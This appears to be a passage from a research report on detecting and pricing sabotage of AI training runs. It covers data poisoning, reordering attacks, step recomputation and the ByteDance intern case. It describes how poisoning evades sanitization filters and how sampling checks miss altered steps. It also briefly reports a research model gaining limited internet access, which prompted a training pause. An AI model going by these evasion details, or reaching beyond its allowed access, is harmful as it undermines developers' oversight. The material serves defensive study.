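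Banerjee and Aarne are right about large, general damage. A fall of several points in the average score across many benchmarks would stand out, and a developer with a reasonable forecast would also notice a rise in loss like the 0.17 from the worst attack that SENTINEL missed. Their position is much weaker for a rise in loss of about 0.01 or less, which is within the normal variation of small models and would take dozens of runs to confirm. Between these sizes, detection depends on how well the developer can predict the result of a clean run, which is harder when training methods change quickly. Even a large decline can go unnoticed if it affects something the benchmarks don't measure, such as performance on noisy inputs.

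## Checking the data, the order and the computation

Developers can also look for tampering without measuring the model's quality. They can compare the data with a record of what they collected, the batches with the order they planned, and the result of a training step with a second calculation of the same step. A mismatch can be a sign of tampering even when the damage is far too small to show up in the loss.

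### Records of where the data came from

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. A developer can store a hash of every document at collection and recompute it just before training. If the two hashes differ, the document has changed in between.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of this kind, along with storage that nobody can overwrite and a log of every filter and edit. They also want more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. The record should include the address and date for each web page and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text.

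Hashes can reveal that an insider swapped data after collection, whether the aim was to ruin the run, weaken the model or slow its learning. They don't help if a page was already poisoned when the crawler downloaded it, because its hash will match the one recorded at download. If a developer later discovers a poisoned site, however, they can use records of where each document came from to find everything collected from that site.

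Filters have to catch the rest. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting documents that a filter should reject, to test whether someone has tampered with it. They also calculate that a filter that removes 99.9% of poison could still let through enough for a backdoor if the attacker's text made up 0.00029% of a very large corpus. Untargeted poisoning needs much more text, so the same filter would be more useful against it, cutting a poison rate of 1% to about 0.001%. But a filter that wrongly discarded 1% of good text would remove 100 billion useful tokens from a ten-trillion-token corpus.

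### Outlier removal and its guarantees

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived a limit on the damage that any poison can do to a linear classifier once a filter has removed the most unusual training examples. Their filter discards examples that lie too far from the centre of their class.

Suppose the attacker adds r poisoned examples for every clean one. Then for any choice of weights θ,

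clean loss after training ≤ total loss after training ≤ L(θ) + r · m(θ)

The total loss is the summed loss on clean and poisoned examples, divided by the number of clean ones. L(θ) is the average clean loss at weights θ, and m(θ) is the largest loss at θ of any example that could pass the filter. The first inequality holds because losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned examples can't lower the total. The second holds because training finds the weights with the lowest total loss, which can't be higher than the total at θ.

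For example, suppose a model with certain weights has a clean loss of 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any example that passes the filter. Adding 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones then can't raise the trained model's clean loss above 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.11. This limit is approximate because it assumes that the model does about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter discards little useful clean data.

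The table shows the error rates their attacks produced. Dogfish is a set of dog and fish photographs, and IMDB is a set of reviews that the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Dataset | Poisoned examples per 100 clean | Error without poison | Error when the filter knows the true class centres | Error when the filter estimates them from the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 30 | 1% | at most 4% (proven limit 7%) | 40% |
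| Dogfish | 30 | 1% | at most 4% (proven limit 10%) | 22% |
| IMDB | 3 | 12% | 23% | not tested |

A real filter has to estimate the true centres from data that include the poison, and a large amount of poison shifts the estimates. With five or fewer poisoned images per hundred clean ones, Steinhardt and colleagues could still guarantee a good result on both image datasets. Reviews were harder to protect because they contain nearly 90,000 different words, most of them irrelevant to the verdict, which gives an attacker many ways to build an example that passes the filter.

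The proof also assumes that training reaches the lowest possible total loss. That is reasonable for a convex loss but not for a deep network, where poison might lead training into a bad region. The guarantee therefore doesn't extend to language models.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five automatic filters, each fitted to the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Each filter used a different warning sign, such as a high loss or a long distance to the nearest similar examples. The filters stopped all the older attacks tested, but not the paper's new ones. With three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, the new attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and the error on the IMDB reviews from 12% to 29%.

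These attacks worked because poison doesn't have to look unusual. An attacker can give a poisoned example near neighbours by adding several similar ones, and the example can have a low loss because the poisoned model has learned to fit it. However, the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which a stranger on the web would not. The models were linear classifiers. A person reading the poisoned emails might still have found them odd.

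Researchers have since extended guarantees to neural networks, but the guarantees are often too loose to be useful. One approach calculates the range of values each weight could take under any allowed poison. It overestimates the range at each step, so after many steps the guarantee may allow almost any model.

In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoided this by treating a whole training run as a single optimization problem and solving it exactly. Their method finds the true worst case, but they applied it only to linear models with between 80 and 320 training examples. On a set of 100 points, they could prove the worst case within an hour only when the attacker flipped five or fewer labels. Older methods gave no guarantees in these tests, partly because the datasets were so small.

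Sosnin and colleagues also looked for the poison that would most hinder a model from converging. An attacker who altered 50 of 320 training values in a medical dataset could keep the loss oscillating. Each guarantee covers only one random seed, and language models are far too large for this method.

### Fixing the order in advance

Shumailov and colleagues slowed or ruined training by changing the order of the data without altering any examples, so hashes of individual documents would not reveal their attacks. A developer can detect this kind of attack by choosing a random order before the run and checking that the batches arrive in that order.

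*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how a trainer can make the random seed hard to rig by computing it from the dataset. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different order, so an attacker can't easily choose harmful data and a harmful order together. The dataset has to be large, because an attacker could try every possible order of a very small one. The method also requires the starting weights to be drawn from the seed, which would rule out the rearranged weights that Grosse and colleagues studied.

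To check the order, the training machines can hash each batch as it arrives, and a separate computer can redraw the batches from the seed and compare the hashes. The hashes take little storage. A common type is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for all 450,000 steps of K2-Horizon's largest run would fill about 14 megabytes.

An outsider who doesn't trust the developer's log can examine the checkpoints instead, because a model tends to fit the examples it has just seen unusually well. This test shows whether an example was used between the right two checkpoints, but not when in that interval.

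An order check can't detect poisoned documents, because they appear in their planned positions. Engineers also change the order for good reasons, such as skipping a batch after a loss spike, so they have to log each exception and the reason for it.

### Repeating selected steps

Another machine can check a training step by starting from the same weights, batch and settings and doing the calculation again. Repeating every step would double the cost of the run, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose a developer repeats 1% of the steps, and an attacker has altered k of them. Each altered step has a 99% chance of not being in the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is

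1 − 0.99ᵏ

| Altered steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

In a run of 450,000 steps, 300 steps are less than 0.07%. Random repeats therefore work best against an attack that makes small changes over a long time, which is also the hardest kind to see in the loss. They would probably miss an attack that altered only one step, but if that step ruined the model, the loss would jump noticeably.

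On average, about 100 altered steps pass before one is caught. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that some attacks damage training within a few steps, so detection may come too late. The engineers would then have to roll back to a checkpoint from before the first altered step, which may be much earlier than the step they caught.

The table applies when the second machine is honest and repeats the whole step, and the attacker can't predict the sample. Repeating only part of a step takes less computation. Ma and colleagues suggest running one spare copy of the model that repeats a single worker's calculation at each step. With 1,000 model copies in the run, this would add about 0.1% to the computation, but each worker would be checked only about once in 1,000 steps.

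### Why honest machines can disagree

This comparison works only if two honest machines get exactly the same answer. Often they don't, because they may add and round numbers in a different order, which also makes whole runs hard to repeat. Chips with different numbers of cores or amounts of memory split up a long sum in different ways. Even a single chip may add in a different order if the same numbers are arranged differently in its memory.

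Ma and colleagues fixed the order with their compiler, the software that turns a program into chip instructions. Their 15 healthy machines gave identical results.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, wanted different types of chip to agree as well, so they rewrote common operations in a library called RepOps. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, where each number in the result is a sum of products:

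Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₙBₙⱼ

The numbers in C don't depend on each other, so the chip can calculate many of them at once and in any order. Within each sum, RepOps always adds the terms in the same order. This leaves some of the chip's capacity unused. Training a Llama model with about a billion parameters took 67% longer with RepOps on Nvidia's A100 chip and nearly five times as long on the less powerful T4. RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one chip at a time, whereas large runs use lower precision on thousands of chips.

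### How companies look for faulty chips

Large developers already repeat some calculations to find hardware faults. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training run in which the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared results from each chip to find the source of the error. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. Finding a faulty machine took a few minutes, compared with many hours in earlier runs.

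Google's system repeats only steps that already look suspicious, so it can catch a fault only if some measurement shows it. One faulty machine that Ma and colleagues studied kept producing wrong gradients while its training loss stayed the same as a healthy machine's.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at ByteDance that checks the arithmetic itself. To check a matrix multiplication, it computes the sum of the result in a second way. For example, multiplying the row (2, 3) by a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) gives (17, 14), which adds up to 31. The rows of the matrix add up to 5 and 7, and 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 is also 31. For large matrices, this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

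Rounding can make the two totals differ slightly even on a healthy chip, so the system repeats any suspicious calculation when the chip would otherwise be idle and reports a fault only if the repeat confirms it. Across 35 million chip-hours, it found 18 incidents and 13 faulty chips, and slowed training by 0.86%. Most of the incidents had not triggered the training software's usual alarms.

Small errors are harder to catch. The method in *TrainSDC* detected 71% of deliberately introduced faults in one small language model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught just over 40% of faults that corrupted only ten values. Altenbernd and colleagues found that repeating the latest step as soon as an update looked harmful limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

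These systems are meant to catch faulty hardware, and much of the checking runs on the developer's own training machines. In a shared run, a dishonest participant could report that its calculations had passed.

### Settling a dispute between two trainers

Verde is a method for checking training done on machines that the client doesn't trust. The client gives the same job to two or more trainers and compares their final weights. If the weights differ, a referee with very little computing power can work out who is wrong.

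In a job of a million steps, each trainer sends hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree. The error must lie in the 10,000 steps before it. The trainers run those steps again and send 100 new hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. They rerun those in a third round, which narrows it to one step. In total, the trainers repeat 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the job.

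A single step contains many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The trainers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee looks for the first operation where the hashes differ. If the trainers agree on that operation's inputs but not its output, the referee does the calculation itself. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

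If at least one trainer is honest, the referee will accept the right result. If all the trainers are dishonest and submit the same wrong weights, there is no dispute to settle. The method also requires at least two trainers to do the whole job. With the 67% slowdown from RepOps, two trainers would use about 3.3 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct would make the second trainer unnecessary, but producing it takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the calculation itself.

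### Correct calculations with harmful instructions

Repeating a step only shows whether a machine followed its instructions. The result of a training step depends on its inputs:

new weights and optimizer state = step(old weights and optimizer state, batch, code, settings)

Two machines that correctly follow the same instructions on the same data produce the same result, so their hashes match even if the batch contains poisoned text. The hashes also match if an insider has raised the learning rate or changed the code to discard part of the gradient. The random-seed bug that made Hugging Face restart its run was also in the instructions, so repeating the steps would have reproduced it.

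An exact repeat also doesn't show how long the original step took. A worker that always returns the right answer late would pass.

### Controlling who can change a run

A developer therefore also has to control who can change the code, the settings and the data. Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict limits on access, approval by more than one person for important changes, and programmes to detect insider threats. Requiring a second approval stops one insider from acting alone if the reviewer understands the change well enough to spot the harm.

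They also recommend logs that nobody can secretly rewrite. One way is to include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks its link to the next one. If a run goes wrong, engineers can use the log to see what changed and who approved it.

Banerjee and Aarne suggest signing checkpoints cryptographically so that nobody can replace the weights unnoticed. This is harder during training because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with. Keeping a copy from each step would solve the problem but take too much storage. At two bytes per weight, the weights alone from every step of K2-Horizon's largest run would fill about 340 million gigabytes.

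These are proposals, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many would slow researchers down, which discourages companies from adopting them. For example, they suggest making different teams responsible for different data filters so that no insider knows the whole system. But they warn that this could lead to worse filters and leave a few people with a lot of power.

Developers can also test hardware before using it. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study has each machine train a small language model and compares the results with known correct values. It repeats the tests when a customer returns a machine. Some machines passed at first but began to fail after they were used in training.

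Tests of this kind miss many faults. Lei and colleagues say that standard diagnostic tools catch about 70% of faults and can take more than eight hours to find one faulty chip. Faults may appear only now and then, or only when the chip computes with certain numbers. When the team ran the same small training job 50 times on a chip known to be faulty, only one run went wrong.

Small trial runs can test software as well. If a code change isn't supposed to affect the results, a developer can train for a few hundred steps with the old and new versions, using a fixed order of operations, and check that the final weights are identical. Timing both versions would also reveal a change that slows every step, which the data, order and recomputation checks can't detect. If a change is supposed to improve training, the weights will differ anyway, so reviewers have to judge the code and the trial results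 themselves. A small trial also can't reveal problems that appear only late in a run or on thousands of chips.

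## What a spoiled or delayed run costs and who would want to cause it

These checks take staff time and computing power. How much a developer should spend on them depends on what a spoiled run would cost and whether anyone has a reason to spoil it.

### The price of one run

AI companies rarely publish what it costs to train a model, so most figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending and hardware, estimates that xAI used 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train its 2025 model Grok 4. At rental prices of about $2 an hour, this comes to $490 million. The figure is uncertain because it relies on xAI's often vague public statements.

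The same number of chip-hours can mean a short run on many chips or a longer one on fewer. Training Grok 4 would take about 15 weeks on 100,000 H100s and about seven weeks on 200,000.

Epoch AI also lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but companies may since have paid for larger ones without disclosing them. In 2024, Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.2 billion. However, *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, and the most expensive run in the chart still cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The chart includes only models whose cost Epoch has estimated.

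The final run is the one that produces the model a company releases. Before it, engineers run many experiments to find out which methods work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three companies divided their research budgets:

| Company and period | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
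| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released. The shares are rough, because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the chips ran and what an hour on them cost. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if the final runs of its video models are left out.

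An attack on only the final run would leave most of a year's research spending unaffected. A fault in shared software or data could also spoil the experiments before it and lead engineers to choose worse methods for the final run.

Total spending has grown quickly. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though this also covers serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

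### One budget and three faults

Take an illustrative run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour:

100,000 × 24 × 100 × $2 = $480 million

Each day of training costs $4.8 million, and each hour costs $200,000.

Suppose the loss explodes and a monitor raises the alarm within an hour. The last good checkpoint is an hour older than the fault, and the engineers need two hours to restart. The run loses four hours, or $800,000. A 2,500-step rollback, like the one in K2-Horizon's largest run, would cost a little under $3 million at these prices.

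Suppose a fault makes every step take 10% longer and nobody notices. The run takes 110 days instead of 100, and the extra ten days cost $48 million. If the developer had to stop on day 100, the model would get only 91% of its planned training.

Poisoning is most expensive when it damages the model from the first day of training and the developer discovers the damage only by testing the finished model. If the damage requires a complete restart, the developer has to pay for the whole run again.

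| Fault | Time until discovery | Compute lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 1 hour | $0.8 million | 4 hours |
| Steps 10% slower | Never | $48 million | 10 days |
| Quality loss that requires a restart | 100 days | $480 million | 100 days, plus the investigation |

Apart from the cost of the repair itself, the loss in each case is approximately

price per day × share of the work lost × days until discovery

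Although the crash stops all useful work and the slowdown wastes only an eleventh of each day, the slowdown costs 60 times as much because it lasts for the whole run. If the developer had discovered the slowdown after 11 days, it would have cost one day of training, or $4.8 million. The poisoned data would have cost $48 million if discovered after ten days and $240 million if discovered after 50.

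A complete restart is often unnecessary. By the scaling law used earlier, a developer can make up for a quality loss equivalent to 10% of the compute by training for about 11% longer, which would cost $53 million. It could also release the slightly weaker model. A developer would normally choose the cheapest option, so few quality losses would cost the full $480 million. The cost could exceed that only if the engineers failed to find the cause and the second run went wrong too.

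Investigations also cost money, even if the chips stand idle. Across Epoch's range of electricity prices, power accounts for only about 5% to 13% of the cost of training Grok 4, so switching the chips off saves little. Contracts can make idle time just as expensive for companies that rent their chips. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale lists computing contracts worth $630 billion. Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value, and has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

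A hidden slowdown could cost more than the table shows if it were in software that the developer also uses for experiments. With a yearly R&D compute budget of $5 billion, steps that take 10% longer would waste about $455 million, nearly as much as the whole illustrative run cost, though no single project would look badly wrong.

### Lost calendar time

Buying more computing power doesn't recover the weeks a developer loses to a spoiled or delayed run. How much the delay matters depends mainly on what the developer's competitors do in that time.

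Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully, or about $127 million a day. If a new model would have raised that by 4%, each day's delay would cost about $5 million in sales, slightly more than a day of the illustrative run costs. The 4% is an example, and some of the sales might be delayed rather than lost.

Algorithmic progress during a delay can lower the cost of a restarted run, but only if the developer switches to the newer methods. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Over 100 days, that is a factor of about 1.35, so a restarted run could match the original plan with 26% less compute, for about $355 million. Epoch's range is twofold to sixfold a year, which would put the saving between 17% and 39%.

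Competitors can use newer methods too, so a delayed model may meet its original target and still be behind theirs. A 100-day delay sets a developer back much further when progress is fast, and Cotra and colleagues found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times as quickly since February 2026 as it did before.

Epoch AI calculates that training for more than about nine months is uneconomic, because a developer who started later could use better chips and algorithms. Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and at that rate would reach the limit around 2027. A 10% slowdown would add almost four weeks to a nine-month run and could make it uneconomic.

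### The ByteDance case

The best-documented accusation of deliberate interference with a company's model training comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously" interfering with training (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern*). The $10 million damage figure in the article's headline comes from social media posts.

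ByteDance said that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars and of 8,000 affected chips were "seriously exaggerated", and that its commercial projects and large models had not been harmed.

The company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). The company alleges that the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 out of dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources.

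South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* reports, indirectly from an unnamed source inside ByteDance, that the former intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations. The former intern did not immediately respond to emails, according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

A Beijing district court accepted the case, but no verdict seems to be public. In December 2024, a paper the accused had co-written won an award from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

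The $1.1 million claim fits the company's account better than the rumours. At $2 per chip-hour, running 8,000 chips for two months would cost about $23 million, while $1.1 million would pay for only about 380 chips over the same period. A claim for damages doesn't have to match the actual loss, and chip prices in China may differ. But legal experts cited by TechNode thought the amount was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power.

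If the allegations are true, someone with ordinary access was able to disrupt a project for up to two months, but that doesn't show that the same person could have damaged one of ByteDance's main models, which the company says were unaffected.

### Who would gain from a ruined run

Banerjee and Aarne list personal grievance, ideology and recruitment by a foreign intelligence service among the motives for insiders. They consider insiders moderately likely to attack, since legitimate access makes success easier but the legal penalties are severe. Their ratings cover all tampering with a model, including backdoors, so untargeted sabotage alone should be less likely.

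Criminals seem unlikely to be a leading threat, because a ruined run gives them nothing to sell, and ransomware and the theft of model weights pay better. A rival company would benefit from the delay, but so would the victim's other competitors, and only the saboteur would risk prosecution.

Terrorist groups might try to poison public datasets, which takes less skill than breaking into a developer's systems. Banerjee and Aarne think these groups are moderately likely to attempt an attack but less likely than a state to succeed. Activists already try to poison public data because damaging AI systems is itself their aim, though no one has shown that their efforts have made a trained language model worse.

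Governments have the most resources and could gain more from a rival's delay, but Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at current levels of capability. They argue that the US and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet essential to developing weapons. They expect this to change and point out that states have sabotaged important technology before. The Stuxnet malware, for example, targeted a nuclear programme. A state that attacked a US company would also risk retaliation if investigators traced the attack to it.

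### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a theory of deterrence on states' motive to sabotage rival AI projects. They argue that the first country to develop AI far beyond human ability could dominate all the others. Other countries would therefore sabotage any project that came close, and each country would hold back because it expected this. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected, is an early step in the escalation. Later steps include open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

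Wildeford and Delaney respond in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on conditions that AI doesn't meet. Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but AI improves gradually, so a government may not know when a rival has gone too far. It may not even see the progress if the rival trains in hidden data centres or spreads the work across many sites.

Replies beneath the article defend the proposal and suggest that governments could set the limit at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. Such a project would probably take months, giving rivals time to notice and disrupt it. Governments could also agree to keep their computing in a few large centres and disclose what they use it for. That would make a project easier to watch, but countries would have to agree to remain vulnerable.

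The victim may also struggle to tell who carried out an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Uncertainty about the attacker protects a saboteur from retaliation, but it weakens deterrence, because a government can't respond to a threat if it doesn't know who made it.

If the victim identifies the attacker, the conflict could escalate. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the 2018 US nuclear posture review said the US might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Damaging one run covertly is less provocative than bombing a data centre, but the attacker can't be sure how the victim would react.

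The attack might also fail to stop the project, because a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. According to the replies, states can cripple any current large-scale project, and although nuclear deterrence is more stable than MAIM, the article exaggerates MAIM's difficulties.

Quiet degradation has a further weakness as a deterrent. If the engineers blame bad luck for a disappointing model, their government doesn't learn that a rival is threatening it and has no reason to slow down. If the attacker reveals the sabotage, the engineers know to look for it and may be able to recover from a checkpoint. Without seeing the developer's internal tests, the attacker may also be unable to tell whether the sabotage worked. A state could still use hidden sabotage to gain time, because that requires only that the victim fall behind. In the illustrative run, the state would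 gain ten days from the slowdown and a little over three months from the restart.

### When a developer can afford to start again

An untargeted attack can cost the developer more when retraining is expensive, but the price of the whole run matters only if they have to discard most of it. Frequent checkpoints reduce the loss from a sudden crash to hours of training, however expensive the run is. They don't help when the fault is older than the oldest checkpoint the developer has kept.

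Large developers also have a lot of computing power they could use to repeat a spoiled run. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, divided roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers. The R&D half could in theory repeat the illustrative run in about 12 days, but OpenAI rents most of its chips from several cloud companies and couldn't easily use them all for one run.

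Customers and training compete for the same chips, and Anthropic schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A restart might therefore add little to the company's bills but force it to postpone experiments or serve fewer customers.

Even without an attack, very large runs sometimes produce disappointing results. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI's competitors had better algorithms.

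OpenAI has shown that a large developer can cope with a temporary halt. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the illustrative run, an 11-day halt would cost about $53 million if all the chips stood idle, slightly more than the undetected slowdown. But OpenAI chose when to stop and had no reason to discard its earlier training. A developer that finds a hidden fault may have to investigate it and also repeat much of the training.

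The damage from a spoiled run depends as much on the size of the developer as on the price of the run. Repeating the illustrative run would take about 1% of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. By Denain and Wu's estimates, repeating a year's final runs would take about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute budget for 2024 but more than a fifth of MiniMax's for the period they studied. A university or start-up that has saved up for a single run may be unable to repeat it, even if the run costs far less than $480 million.

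An expensive run also justifies more spending on checks. Repeating a random 1% of the steps would add about $4.8 million to the illustrative budget. This would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of repeating the whole run by more than one percentage point, even before counting the 100 days saved. The developer might do more good by spending the same money on checking the data, since repeating steps can't reveal poisoned text.
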